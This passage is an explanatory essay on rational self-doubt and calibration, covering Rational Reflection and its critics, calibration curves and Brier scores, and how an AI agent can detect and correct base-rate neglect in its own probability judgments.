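Cr(A given that the rational credence in A is n) = n

Here Cr is the agent's own credence, and the rational credence is the one a perfectly rational person would have in the agent's situation, with the same evidence. An agent who knows the rational credence should adopt it. One who doesn't should average its possible values, weighted by how probable each is. If Ava thinks the rational credence is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.8, the average is 0.7 and she can keep her current credence. If Brayden thinks it is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.6, he should lower his to 0.55.

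Aisha's case works the same way. She can't tell whether her readings make it 99% or 1% probable that she has enough fuel. After the warning, the two seem equally likely, so the average is 50%.

Christensen uses a similar observation to explain why hypoxia calls for less confidence even though it doesn't push pilots' answers in a particular direction. A pilot who is nearly certain could be far more confident than she should be, but not far less, because her confidence can hardly go any higher. So an undirected impairment is still a reason to move extreme credences towards the middle.

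The principle also avoids the coherence problem, because Ava can be certain that her credence is 0.7 and still be unsure whether 0.7 is the rational credence.

### The unmarked clock

Rational Reflection fails in the case of Chloe and her unmarked clock, as simpler numbers than before make clear. Suppose the hand is at 20, and that this makes it rational for her to have a credence of 0.6 in 20 and 0.2 in each of 19 and 21. The same pattern holds wherever the hand is, so if it is really at 19 or 21, her credence in 20 should be only 0.2. Chloe knows all this. Her expected value for the rational credence in 20 is therefore

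0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44

According to Rational Reflection, she should lower her credence in 20 from 0.6 to 0.44. But we assumed that 0.6 was the rational credence for her to have.

If the rational pattern were instead the flatter one, with 0.44 in the middle, and Chloe knew that it held wherever the hand was, the same averaging would lower her credence in the middle position to about 0.31. Repeating the averaging would eventually leave her with equal credence in all 60 positions, as if she had never looked at the clock.

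The averaging goes wrong because information about what is rational for Chloe to believe is also information about the clock. A credence of 0.6 in 20 is rational only if the hand is at 20. So if she supposes that 0.6 is the rational credence, she should be certain that the hand is at 20, not 60% confident. If she supposes that the rational credence is 0.2, she should be certain that the hand is somewhere else. Brayden, by contrast, would learn nothing more about who will win from the fact that 0.6 is the rational credence in a Democratic win.

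The conflict also arises without clocks. Dorst notes that Rational Reflection implies that people must always be certain that rationality requires certainty about what credence they should have. The reasoning is simplest for a whole set of credences. Suppose Chloe thinks a certain set might be the rational one for her. On the supposition that it is, she should be certain that it is. But the principle requires her to adopt that set on this supposition, so the set must already include certainty that it is the rational one. The same is true of every set she considers possible. Rational Reflection therefore seems to rule out the rational self-doubt it was meant to manage.

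### Elga's amendment and its critics

Adam Elga's solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is to treat the rational credences as an expert who may not know that she is the expert. Suppose an art dealer asks several appraisers about a painting and later finds out which of them is the best. He shouldn't simply adopt what she told him, because she may have been hedging in case the others were better. He should adopt what she would think if she also knew that she was the best. Elga calls the resulting principle New Rational Reflection:

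Cr(A given that Pr is ideal) = Pr(A given that Pr is ideal)

Pr stands for a set of credences that might be ideally rational. Only the right-hand side changes, where the agent now adds the information that Pr is ideal before deferring to Pr.

This gives the right answer for Chloe. If the hand is at 20, the ideal credences put 0.6 on 20, which rises to 1 when we condition on those credences being ideal. If the hand is at 19 or 21, the ideal credences put 0.2 on 20, which falls to 0 when we condition in the same way. The weighted average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so Chloe can keep her credence.

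Not everyone thinks the original principle needed fixing. Some philosophers deny that Chloe could be rationally uncertain about what her evidence is or what it supports. Christensen also considers the possibility that the pattern describes what is rational for someone who doesn't know about it, but no longer applies once Chloe learns of it. McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, argues that ideal agents make only random errors, not systematic ones, and that Christensen and Elga's use of the clock conflicts with this.

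Other critics, including Lasonen-Aarnio, also reject the amended principle. She thinks it still assumes too much self-knowledge. It also seems to need some fixed points that no one may doubt, such as the claim that rational people revise their credences by Bayes' rule. She would give up all principles of this kind, at least as part of a theory of what evidence supports.

Christensen later objected that New Rational Reflection requires people to defer to whatever turns out to be rational, even if rationality has little to do with truth. Suppose Ava gives a small credence to the theory that it is rational to believe whatever makes one happy. Under the principle, she should shift her beliefs about the election slightly towards what would make her happy. But even if the theory were true, that wouldn't make those beliefs any more accurate. He therefore suggests that people should aim for beliefs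 they think are accurate rather than ones they think are rational.

The principle also has a practical problem, because neither version gives an agent a way to find out what the rational credence is. Aisha could settle on 0.5 only because she knew a fact about reliability, namely how often pilots in her condition get the answer right.

### Matching credence to reliability

Roger White discusses a rule that when someone draws a conclusion, her credence in it should equal the reliability she would have expected of herself beforehand. She has to estimate that reliability without relying on the reasoning in question, as Independence requires. If she isn't sure how reliable she is, she takes an average. For example, if she thinks it equally likely that she gets 90% or 50% of such questions right, her credence should be 0.7.

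Averaging is easier to justify here than it was for Chloe. Someone who faced many situations like this one would be right in about 70% of them, so a credence of 0.7 would match their accuracy.

Under this rule, we trust a person's judgment as we would a thermometer's readings, only as far as we think it is accurate. The rule gives a confidence of 0.5 for Aisha and 0.7 for Alicia. It also blocks the bootstrapping that would let Aisha prove her own reliability. If she is 50% confident in each of her ten answers, she should expect about five to be right, the same number she would expect from guessing.

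"Reliability" can mean several things, and some of them give the wrong credence. Suppose an agent checks 1,000 software libraries, of which 10 contain a security flaw. It gives the right verdict on 90% of the flawed libraries and 90% of the safe ones. It will report a flaw in 9 of the 10 flawed libraries, but also in 99 of the 990 safe ones, so only 9 of its 108 reports of a flaw are correct, or about 8%. The agent is 90% reliable in one sense, but it would be badly overconfident if it put a credence of 0.9 in its next report of a flaw. It needs to know how often its reports of a flaw are correct, which depends partly on how common flaws are.

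### Anton and Ana

Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz think White's rule gives too much weight to higher-order evidence. They imagine that Anton and Ana look at the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose, for example, that the evidence supports the claim that a painting is genuine. Anton evaluates it correctly and concludes that the painting is genuine, while Ana makes a mistake and concludes that it is a forgery. Both then learn that people in their condition are right only 60% of the time.

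Under White's rule, Anton should be 60% confident that the painting is genuine and Ana should be 60% confident that it is a forgery. So the rule treats them as equally rational. Kelly made a similar complaint about Independence, that it excuses Bea's mistake.

Sliwa and Horowitz propose a different rule, evidential calibration. When the evidence favours a claim over its denial, one's credence in the claim should equal the expected reliability of one's best guess. The evidence favours the claim that the painting is genuine, so Anton is right to be 60% confident that it is. Ana should also be 60% confident that it is genuine, even though she concluded the opposite.

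This restores the difference between good and bad reasoning, but gives Ana advice she can't follow. She doesn't know that the evidence favours "genuine", because that is what she got wrong. She can't work out which answer should get the 0.6 just from knowing that she is right 60% of the time.

Evidential calibration also combines two standards that don't fit together very well. It says Anton and Ana should favour the answer the evidence actually supports, but with a confidence set by their expected reliability. Someone who could follow this rule perfectly could always tell which answer the evidence favoured, and would then have little reason to stop at 60%. So the rule seems better as a way of judging Ana's final belief than as a procedure for reaching one. We can say her belief is flawed without supposing that she could have fixed it.

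White's rule and evidential calibration also both ignore how strong the evidence is. Anton ends up at 0.6 whether he found the evidence overwhelming or barely leaned towards "genuine". People are usually right more often when they are more confident, so both rules throw away useful information.

### Roush's calibration curve

Roush keeps this information by asking how reliable an agent is *at each level of confidence*. The calibration curve is the function that gives the answer. In her notation,

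PR(q given that P(q) = x) = y

where P is the agent's credence and PR is an objective probability. In other words, when the agent's credence in q is x, the real chance that q is true is y. The agent is calibrated if y always equals x. Psychologists have measured curves like this for many groups of people and find, for example, that people who are highly confident tend to be overconfident. The curves also vary with a person's profession, temperament and circumstances.

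Suppose our doctor is now 90% confident of an embolism, but learns that when she is 90% confident of such a diagnosis, it is correct only 70% of the time. Roush derives the credence she should have as follows:

1. The doctor's credence in an embolism is 0.9.
2. When her credence is 0.9, the objective probability of an embolism is 0.7.
3. So the objective probability of an embolism is 0.7.
4. Her credence should equal what she takes the objective probability to be.
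5. So her credence should be 0.7.

Step 4 is a version of the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle. Someone who knows that a bent coin has a 70% chance of landing heads, and knows nothing else about how it will land, should be 70% confident in heads. Roush's rule follows from this principle and the laws of probability. If the doctor also revises her credences by Bayes' rule, she will move from 0.9 to 0.7 when she learns about her record.

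Under the rule, people should also sometimes become more confident. If 80% of the diagnoses the doctor makes with 60% confidence are correct, she should raise her confidence in such diagnoses to 80%.

The third step is the most doubtful. The curve describes what happens in general when the doctor is 90% confident, but this patient's case may be different. Perhaps the doctor's record is poor because she is bad at interpreting vague symptoms, whereas this patient has had a clear scan. Lewis's principle has a similar restriction. Once we see that the coin has landed tails, it no longer makes sense to be 70% confident in heads. So the doctor should use the curve only if she has no independent information that sets this case apart from the ones in her record. The information must be independent because otherwise she could always say that this diagnosis is special because she reasoned so well.

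On Roush's approach, the doctor can be coherent and still have a reason to change her mind. She can be 90% confident of the embolism, nearly certain that this is her credence, and fairly sure that she is right only 70% of the time when she is that confident. This combination violates Lewis's principle but not the laws of probability, which don't specify how credences should relate to objective probabilities.

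If she were completely certain of both her credence and her curve, supposing them true would change nothing, and her credence would stay at 0.9. Roush points out that the slightest uncertainty would avoid this. A simpler solution might be to treat "my reasoning gave 0.9" as a fact about how she reasoned rather than a description of the credence she still has.

Ana would at least know what to do under this approach. She looks up how often she is right at her level of confidence and adjusts her credence in "forgery" to match. If she is right 60% of the time, she ends up 60% confident in the wrong answer, which is the result Sliwa and Horowitz wanted to avoid. But she has made the best use of the information she had, and she can't be expected to fix her original mistake from a warning that doesn't identify it.

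### How much of a record is enough

In practice, the doctor never knows her curve exactly. Suppose she has made ten diagnoses at 90% confidence and seven were correct. This could be bad luck, since she would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time even if each diagnosis had a 90% chance of being correct. If she had made 100 diagnoses and 70 were correct, bad luck would be a very implausible explanation.

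One simple way to take this into account is to start with an imaginary record that represents how much she initially trusted herself. Suppose it contains ten diagnoses, nine of them correct. Adding seven correct diagnoses out of ten gives 16 out of 20, so her credence should fall from 0.9 to 0.8. Adding 70 out of 100 instead gives 79 out of 110, or about 0.72. A doctor with more initial trust in herself would start with a longer imaginary record and move more slowly. No length is obviously correct, so two reasonable people could respond somewhat differently to the same track record.

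Calibration curves based on many different questions can also produce incoherent results. Suppose a detective is sure that exactly one of three suspects is guilty, and his credences in their guilt are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. His record shows that claims he holds at 0.6 are true half the time, while claims he holds at 0.2 are true 20% of the time. Correcting each credence separately gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 0.9 instead of 1. This happens because his record for 0.2 includes many claims that have nothing to do with cases like this one. He needs a further adjustment, such as dividing each figure by 0.9, or a better account of where his errors come from.

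### Correcting only once

Suppose a record shows that claims an agent holds at 0.9 are true 70% of the time, and claims it holds at 0.7 are true 60% of the time. The agent's reasoning gives a new claim a credence of 0.9, and the agent uses the record to correct this to 0.7. Since its credence is now 0.7, it might seem that the agent should use the record again and lower it to 0.6.

Correcting the agent's confidence a second time, from 0.7 to 0.6, would be a mistake. The 60% figure comes from claims for which the agent's reasoning initially gave 0.7, but for the new claim it gave 0.9. Of the claims for which it gives 0.9, 70% are true, so one correction to 0.7 makes the agent calibrated on these claims. A second would make it underconfident, because it would be 60% confident in claims that are true 70% of the time.

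The curve takes raw verdicts as its input, meaning the credences that the agent's reasoning yields before any correction. So the agent needs to remember which credences it has already corrected. An agent that writes a corrected figure in its notes can easily mistake it for a fresh judgment later and correct it again. The same mistake can happen within a single judgment. A doctor who knows that she is overconfident may say 0.8 when the case feels like 0.9. If the curve describes her judgments from before she began making this adjustment, looking up 0.8 will correct for her overconfidence twice.

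A second correction can be justified if there is new evidence. Suppose the agent records its *corrected* credences and finds that claims it has corrected to 0.7 now turn out to be true only 65% of the time. The old curve may have been inaccurate, or the agent's reasoning may have changed. Either way, the agent has learned something about its present performance that the first correction didn't take into account.

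### Measuring calibration

The expected calibration error is a common measure of calibration. To calculate it, we group claims by confidence, such as those from 0.8 to 0.9. In each group, we take the gap between the average confidence and the fraction of claims that are true. We then average the gaps, weighting each by its group's share of all the claims. If an agent makes 60 claims at 0.9, of which 42 are true, and 40 claims at 0.6, of which 24 are true, the gaps are 0.2 and 0. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

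This measure can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose an agent makes 50 claims with confidence 0.8, all of them true, and 50 with confidence 1, of which 40 are true. In a single group, their average confidence is 0.9 and 90% are true, so the measured error is zero. But the agent was underconfident about the first 50 claims and overconfident about the rest. Smaller groups would reveal this, but they contain fewer claims and so give noisier results.

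Errors in confidence can also cancel out between subjects. An agent that is right about 95% of chemistry questions and 65% of history questions looks perfectly calibrated if it answers equally many of each and always reports 80% confidence. Separate calibration curves for each subject would show that it should be more confident about chemistry and less confident about history.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between an agent's credences and the truth, so lower scores are better. It is the same penalty that made suspending judgment the better plan for Aisha. Of the 100 claims to which the agent's reasoning gave 0.9, 70 are true. On these claims, the raw credence of 0.9 scores 0.25, the corrected credence of 0.7 scores 0.21, and the twice-corrected credence of 0.6 scores 0.22.

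Unlike the expected calibration error, the Brier score also rewards agents for distinguishing true claims from false ones. Suppose it rains on 50 out of 100 days, and three forecasters predict the weather each day. The first always gives rain a 50% chance. The second gives it a 90% chance on 50 days, 45 of which are rainy, and a 10% chance on the other 50, 5 of which are rainy. The third divides the days the same way as the second but gives chances of 100% and 0% instead of 90% and 10%.

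| Forecaster | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.09 |
| 100% or 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but useless to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella, since he says the same thing every day. The third is overconfident but much more helpful. We could correct her forecasts by replacing 100% with 90% and 0% with 10%, which would make them identical to the second forecaster's. No such correction would help the first forecaster, because his forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

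Aisha has the same problem after she corrects for hypoxia. If she puts a credence of 0.5 in each answer she reaches at that altitude, and half of them are right, she is perfectly calibrated. But she still doesn't know whether she can reach Hawaii. To find out, she would have to descend and redo the calculation, or radio her gauge readings to someone on the ground.

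## Detecting and correcting one specific error

Aisha cannot improve on a credence of 0.5 because hypoxia makes her answers wrong without pushing them in any particular direction. Other errors have a pattern, and an agent that finds the pattern can work out what it should have concluded, which is better than only trusting its conclusions less. Base-rate neglect is a convenient example because psychologists have measured it in people since the 1960s and it needs only a few lines of arithmetic to describe.

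### An agent that forgets how rare flaws are

Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common something is when judging a particular case. Suppose an agent reviews software libraries, 1% of which contain a security flaw. In one library it finds a suspicious way of handling user input. Half of flawed libraries have this feature, compared with 5% of safe ones, so the likelihood ratio is 10.

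Out of 10,000 libraries, 100 are flawed, and 50 of those have the feature. But 495 of the 9,900 safe libraries have it too. The chance that this library is flawed is therefore 50 in 545, or 9.2%.

The agent estimates a 61% probability of a flaw. It read the code well and correctly judged how suspicious the feature is, but it gave little weight to how rare flaws are.

People make the same mistake. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) reviews decades of experiments on it, including a well-known problem about taxis. In a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, a witness to a night-time accident says that the cab was Green. She identifies colours correctly 80% of the time. The chance that she is right is about 41%. When the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel posed this problem, the most common answer was 80%, which is the witness's reliability without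 the base rate taken into account. Only about 10% of participants came close to 41%.

### An error model

To correct the agent, we need an error model, which is an explicit hypothesis about how its actual update rule departs from the correct one. The economist David Grether introduced a suitable one in 1980:

log posterior odds = *a* × log prior odds + *b* × log likelihood ratio

Here the prior odds are the base rate written as odds. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers, so Bayes' rule is the case where *a* and *b* are both 1. Without logarithms, the model is:

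posterior odds = (prior odds)^*a* × (likelihood ratio)^*b*

If *a* is less than 1, the agent treats the base rate as closer to 50% than it is, and if *a* is 0 it ignores the base rate completely. If *b* is less than 1, it treats the evidence as weaker than it is.

Our agent has *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 1. The prior odds of a flaw are 1 to 99. Raising 1/99 to the power 0.4 gives 0.159, so the agent reasons as if 14% of libraries were flawed. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 10 gives odds of 1.59, or a probability of 61%. The correct odds are 10/99, or a probability of 9.2%.

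A weight of 0.4 is realistic for humans. Benjamin pools the results of many experiments and estimates *a* at 0.60 overall and 0.43 in the experiments that paid people for accurate answers. He also finds that people usually underuse the evidence, with *b* at 0.38 even when they are paid. He treats these weights as descriptions of behaviour rather than fixed features of the mind, because they change with the problem. For instance, people underuse large samples more than small ones.

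*Belief Bias Identification* (2024), by contrast, estimates *a* at 0.681 and *b* at 2.196, so its participants both neglected base rates and overreacted to the evidence. An agent therefore can't assume that an error model from another agent, or from another kind of question, will fit.

### Detecting the error

If the agent had both the base rate and the likelihood ratio written down, it could combine them and see that 61% was wrong. More often it knows the base rate but reads the code and arrives at an overall judgment without putting a figure on the strength of the evidence. A verdict of 61% could then mean either that the evidence was very strong, with a likelihood ratio of about 158, and the verdict is correct, or that the likelihood ratio was only 10 and the agent neglected the base rate.

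The agent can find out whether it has the error by checking whether claims like this one turn out to be true. Suppose it starts with 20% credence that it has the error and 80% that its reasoning is sound. It assigns a probability of 61% to such claims about several libraries, and security engineers then test the libraries.

1. If the agent is sound, a 61% claim proves false with probability 0.386.
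2. If it has the error, the claim proves false with probability 0.908.
3. The ratio of these is 2.35, so every false claim multiplies the odds that the agent has the error by 2.35.

The odds start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. After one false claim they are 0.59, which is a credence of 37%. Here is what happens if the first three claims all prove false:

| Claims proved false | Credence that it has the error | Credence it should have in its next 61% claim |
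|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 51% |
| 1 | 37% | 42% |
| 2 | 58% | 31% |
| 3 | 77% | 21% |

The last column is the average of 61% and 9.2%, weighted by the probabilities the agent assigns to being sound and to being mistaken. The agent can therefore start correcting itself before it is sure that anything is wrong.

Three false claims don't prove much, since a sound agent would get three in a row about 6% of the time. A single claim that proves true would bring the 77% back down to 33%. But the evidence builds up quickly. An agent with the error would typically see about nine out of ten such claims fail, which would raise its credence in the error to 99%. A sound agent would see about six out of ten succeed, and its credence in the error would fall below 0.01%. (This treats the libraries as unrelated. Ten versions of the same library might count for little more than one.)

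### What the agent needs in order to notice

The agent needs a standard from outside the reasoning it is checking. In the example, the engineers' tests provide that standard. If the agent had asked itself whether the libraries were flawed, it would have weighed the same evidence in the same way and reached the same conclusion.

Besides outcomes, the agent can use Bayes' rule as a standard, since it determines how far a verdict should move when only the base rate changes. The agent can examine the same code twice, first with a stated base rate of 1% and then with 50%. It will say 61% the first time and 91% the second. Its odds have changed by a factor of 6.3 when they should have changed by a factor of 99. Since 6.3 is 99 to the power 0.4, the agent can work out from this comparison alone that *a* is 0.4. Its first answer must not influence the second, which a language model can ensure by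 starting the second examination with an empty context.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran a similar test on people in 1973. They described a man named Jack, who liked carpentry and mathematical puzzles, and asked how likely he was to be an engineer. Some participants were told that the description came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that it came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Benjamin explains that the odds given by the two sets of participants should have differed by a factor of about 5.4, however strongly the description suggested an engineer. Averaged over Jack and four similar descriptions, they differed by a factor of about 1.2. This shows that participants gave too little weight to the mix of engineers and lawyers, and nobody needs to know Jack's actual job to see it.

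Base-rate neglect can also make someone less confident in a claim after seeing evidence for it. In another study that Benjamin discusses, participants started with a 90% probability and then saw a sample that mildly favoured the same conclusion. They should have gone up to about 95%, but the median answer was 70%. Discounting what they already knew lowered their confidence more than the new evidence raised it. An agent that notices this pattern in its own verdicts has good reason to doubt how it is using base rates.

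Second, the agent needs enough cases where flaws are very rare or very common, because these are the informative ones. When a claim and its denial are equally likely beforehand, the prior odds are 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1, so both hypotheses about the agent predict the same verdict. The agent could check a thousand such cases and still be 20% confident that it had the error.

Finally, the agent has to consider the error possible. If it gives base-rate neglect zero credence, no number of false claims will change that. If it starts at 1% rather than 20%, the same three false claims raise its credence to only 12%, and it needs seven in a row to reach the level that three produced from 20%.

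### Why people fail to notice

A list of candidate errors may matter more than the amount of feedback. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) gave people 200 rounds of feedback on a problem with the same numbers as the taxi problem. Participants knew that 15 out of 100 projects were successes and that a test gave the right result 80% of the time. In each round, the computer picked a project at random, and participants estimated its chance of being a success if it tested positive and if it tested negative. They then saw the test result and whether the project had succeeded.

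After a positive test, a project's chance of success is 41%. More than half the participants began by completely ignoring the base rate, which gives an answer of 80%. The average answer fell only from 64% in the first round to 54% in the last. By then, participants had seen about 59 positive tests, and a record of past results was always on the screen. About 24 of those projects would have succeeded, far too few for a chance of 80%, which would have produced about 47.

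A second group never learned the base rate or the reliability of the test, and had only the results to learn from. They ended up at 46%, closer to the right answer than the people who knew more. Esponda and colleagues argue that people with the extra information formed a theory of the problem, which made them confident in their first answer and less interested in the results. In another version, participants could lock in their answers. About half of those who knew the figures did so within 20 rounds, compared with 6% of those who didn't.

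The simplest remedy was to tell participants after the first round that their answers were wrong, without saying why. This lowered the average to 43% by the end, and summarising the results in a table lowered it to 44%. So most of these people were able to learn from the outcomes but lacked a reason to think they needed to.

### Restoring the missing weight

Once the agent knows that *a* is 0.4, it can correct its verdict. The raw verdict already includes 0.4 of the log prior odds, so the agent needs to add the missing 0.6. This means multiplying its odds by (1/99)^0.6, or dividing them by about 15.8. Its odds fall from 1.59 to 0.101, which corresponds to the correct probability of 9.2%.

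The agent doesn't need to know the likelihood ratio to do this, because the strength of the evidence is already in the raw verdict at its full weight. If *b* were also wrong, the agent would have to take the verdict apart first:

corrected log odds = log prior odds + (raw log odds − *a* × log prior odds) ÷ *b*

The correction depends on the base rate. If 10% of libraries were flawed, a raw verdict of 61% should become 30%. If half were flawed, it should stay at 61%, and if 80% were flawed, it should rise to 79%. The same error makes the agent overconfident about rare things and underconfident about common ones, so telling it to be more cautious would sometimes make its estimates worse.

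The correction also depends on how many times the agent updates. Suppose it finds two clues, each with a likelihood ratio of about 3.2, which together are as strong as the single clue in the example. If it weighs them together, it says 61% as before. If it forms a verdict after the first clue and uses that as its starting point for the second, it discounts the base rate twice and says 71%. Dividing the final odds by 15.8 would then give 13%, which is too high. The agent needs to correct the first verdict before it considers the second clue. An agent that reads files one at a time and updates after each will have to correct its verdict every time.

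### Lowering confidence or repairing the rule

The agent could instead adjust its confidence with a calibration curve. To compare the two methods, suppose half of the agent's 61% claims are about libraries with a base rate of 1%, where the correct confidence is 9.2%. The other half are about questions with even prior odds, where the agent's error makes no difference and 61% is correct.

Overall, about 35% of these claims are true, so a single calibration curve moves every 61% to 35%. Repairing the rule moves the first kind to 9.2% and leaves the second kind alone. Here are the Brier scores for each method (lower is better):

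| Method | Base rate of 1% | Even prior odds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.356 | 0.237 | 0.297 |
| Move every 61% to 35% | 0.152 | 0.305 | 0.228 |
| Repair the weight on the base rate | 0.083 | 0.237 | 0.160 |

The calibration curve improves the agent's verdicts on average but makes half of them worse. The curve can't distinguish that half, which was already correct, from the rest because the agent gave 61% for all of them. After the correction, the agent is perfectly calibrated on the mixture but badly wrong about both kinds of claim.

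Using a separate curve for each base rate would avoid this, and on these cases it would work exactly as well as repairing the rule. But each curve would need its own record of past results, whereas an agent with a repaired rule can handle a base rate of 3% the first time it encounters one.

The calibration curve doesn't depend on any theory of what went wrong. If an agent knows only that 35% of the claims it makes with 61% confidence are true, it should use the curve rather than guess at a cause just to have something to repair.

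Experiments on people suggest that feedback can change the answers someone gives without fully repairing how they reason. In a 1975 study that Benjamin describes, Donnell and DuCharme told participants the correct probability after each of 60 problems. The participants had been giving the evidence too little weight, and they soon stopped. But on a new type of problem that untrained people usually get right, they gave the evidence too much weight. They seemed to have learned to give more extreme answers rather than to weigh evidence.

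Esponda and colleagues found more encouraging results. After the 200 rounds, they gave both groups a final problem with a new base rate and reliability, and told them the figures. Having only memorised a number would have been little help. The group that had known the original figures all along now did better than the group that hadn't, although some base-rate neglect remained. Working out why their first answers had failed seems to have taught at least some of them something about the rule.

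### Restoring the wrong base rate

Correcting the error can make the estimate worse even when the error model is accurate. Suppose the agent gets only libraries that an automatic scanner has already flagged, and 30% of those are flawed. Unaware of this, the agent keeps using the 1% rate for libraries in general. If the suspicious feature still has a likelihood ratio of 10 among the flagged libraries, the right answer is 81%. The agent first estimates 61% because it gives the 1% rate too little weight, then restores the full weight and lowers its estimate to 9%.

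Once the agent stops neglecting the base rate, it runs a greater risk of using the wrong one. Philosophers and statisticians call choosing which group to count the reference class problem, and it has no general solution. A narrower group resembles the case more closely but usually has fewer records. In this case, though, the agent should count the libraries that reach it in the same way as this one, because the scanner has already used some of the evidence about them.

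### Two errors with the same symptom

Now suppose the agent gives the base rate its full weight but overreacts to evidence, with *b* = 2.2, almost exactly the weight that *Belief Bias Identification* estimated for its participants. The agent then treats a likelihood ratio of 10 as if it were 158, and again says 61% when the right answer is 9.2%.

Three false claims would support this hypothesis as strongly as they support base-rate neglect. If neglect is the only error on the agent's list, the agent will attribute the false claims to neglect and divide its odds by 15.8. This correction will appear to work because it gives the right answer, 9.2%, in the cases that prompted it. But if the agent later finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100, the corrected agent will give 94% when the right answer is about 50%.

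To tell the two errors apart, the agent should look at cases where they produce different answers. With even prior odds and a likelihood ratio of 10, an agent that neglects base rates correctly assigns 91%, while one that overreacts to evidence assigns 99%. Benjamin uses the same idea to separate the weights people give to evidence and to base rates. Cases with equal priors isolate the use of evidence, and cases where the evidence favours neither side isolate the use of base rates. An agent could have both errors, and would then need a record with many combinations of base rate and evidence to estimate both weights.

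A sound agent can also appear to have the error if its records are poor. If we estimate *a* by comparing the agent's verdicts with the prior probabilities it reports, random mistakes in those reports will make the relationship look weaker than it is and push the estimate of *a* towards 0. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) had to deal with this possibility because its participants reported their own priors after looking at a grid. It used the actual priors, which the experimenters knew, to remove the effect of the noise.

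### Repairing what is no longer broken

A correction for base-rate neglect works only if the agent still neglects base rates. If it has stopped, its raw verdict will be the correct 9.2%, and dividing the odds by 15.8 will lower it to 0.6%, an error in the opposite direction.

This could easily happen to a language model agent, since developers sometimes replace the underlying model. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) repeated some of Grether's later experiments with several versions of ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 didn't reason in a Bayesian way. GPT-4 understood the Bayesian approach, and GPT-4o could also calculate the probabilities accurately. Correcting GPT-4o's answers with an error model fitted to GPT-3.5 would have made them worse.

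A partial fix can cause the same problem. If somebody adds "remember to consider base rates" to the agent's instructions, its weight on the base rate might rise from 0.4 to 0.8. Still adding the original correction of 0.6 would then bring the total weight to 1.4 and lower the verdict to 1.6%. So the agent should record which model and instructions produced each verdict, and estimate its weights again when either changes.

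The agent may also make the error only some of the time. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, people who were told nothing about a person correctly gave the base rate. They neglected it when they had a description to consider. If our agent is similar, it will correctly say 1% about a library it hasn't opened yet, and applying the correction would wrongly lower that to 0.06%.

### A checker with the same fault

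Suppose the agent has no engineers to test the libraries, so it asks a second copy of itself to grade its claims. The copy reads the same code, also arrives at 61%, and marks each claim correct because it thinks the library is probably flawed.

If the agent treats these marks as real outcomes, three of them will lower its credence that it has the error from 20% to less than 0.1%, leaving it worse off than it would have been without the checker. This is bootstrapping again, but harder to spot because the marks seem to come from somebody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-doubt points out that Sliwa and Horowitz's rule stops a doctor from building a record like this if he already has evidence that he is unreliable. It is less clear that the rule stops a doctor who starts with no evidence about his reliability.

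The agent can avoid the mistake by asking how likely the checker would be to approve if the agent had the error. A copy with the same weights would approve whether those weights were right or wrong, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the agent's credence that it has the error should stay at 20%.

A different language model would be a better checker only if it tended to make different mistakes, and two models trained on similar text may make similar ones. Trying to attack some of the libraries would be more useful, because a successful attack shows that the flaw is real however the agent or its checker weighs base rates.

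## Corrections as updates to the update rule

When an agent corrects itself for neglecting base rates, it changes both its opinion of one library and how it will respond to suspicious code from then on. An update rule is the procedure an agent uses to turn its prior credences and new evidence into new credences, and the correction replaces one such rule with another. Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a belief, but it is less clear whether it can also describe how an agent should change its update rule.

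### Putting the rule into the model

The conservative answer is that Bayes' rule can handle this too, if the agent treats some feature of its own reasoning as another unknown. The agent that tested itself for base-rate neglect did this when it updated its credence that it had the error.

Suppose another agent repairs bugs. It often concludes from a test's output that a repair works, but it doesn't know how reliable these conclusions are. It considers it equally likely that 90% of them are right and that only 60% are, so it is 75% confident that the next repair it judges successful works. If that repair turns out to be broken, the agent's credence in the 90% hypothesis falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and its confidence in the next such repair falls to 66%.

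The agent only applied Bayes' rule to a larger set of hypotheses. Its original credences already determined that its confidence would be 66% after one failure and 78% after one success, so in that sense it has followed the same rule all along. An observer would still say the update rule had changed, because the same kind of test output used to make the agent 75% confident and now makes it 66% confident.

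In a hierarchical model, some unknown quantities depend on further unknown quantities. Suppose the agent works in several programming languages and assumes that its accuracy in each one varies around some unknown average. Poor results in Python and Java will lower its estimate of that average, and so its trust in its first conclusion about Rust. If it instead treated its accuracy in each language as a separate unknown, those results would give it no reason to be careful in Rust. The agent could add another level for how quickly its accuracy changes over time, which would affect how much weight to give old results.

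Each new level lets the agent revise something it would otherwise have taken for granted. But there is always a highest level, where the agent has to start with some prior, and the agent uses Bayes' rule at every level without revising the rule itself.

Evidence can also cast doubt on how a reasoner updates. Lasonen-Aarnio imagines someone who learns that a drug has made her likely to make mistakes whenever she tries to update by Bayes' rule, although everything seems normal to her. If Bayes' rule is correct, she should use it to update on this news. But if evidence of faulty reasoning defeats the beliefs it produces, the news also defeats any belief she reaches by updating on it.

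### What the prior has already settled

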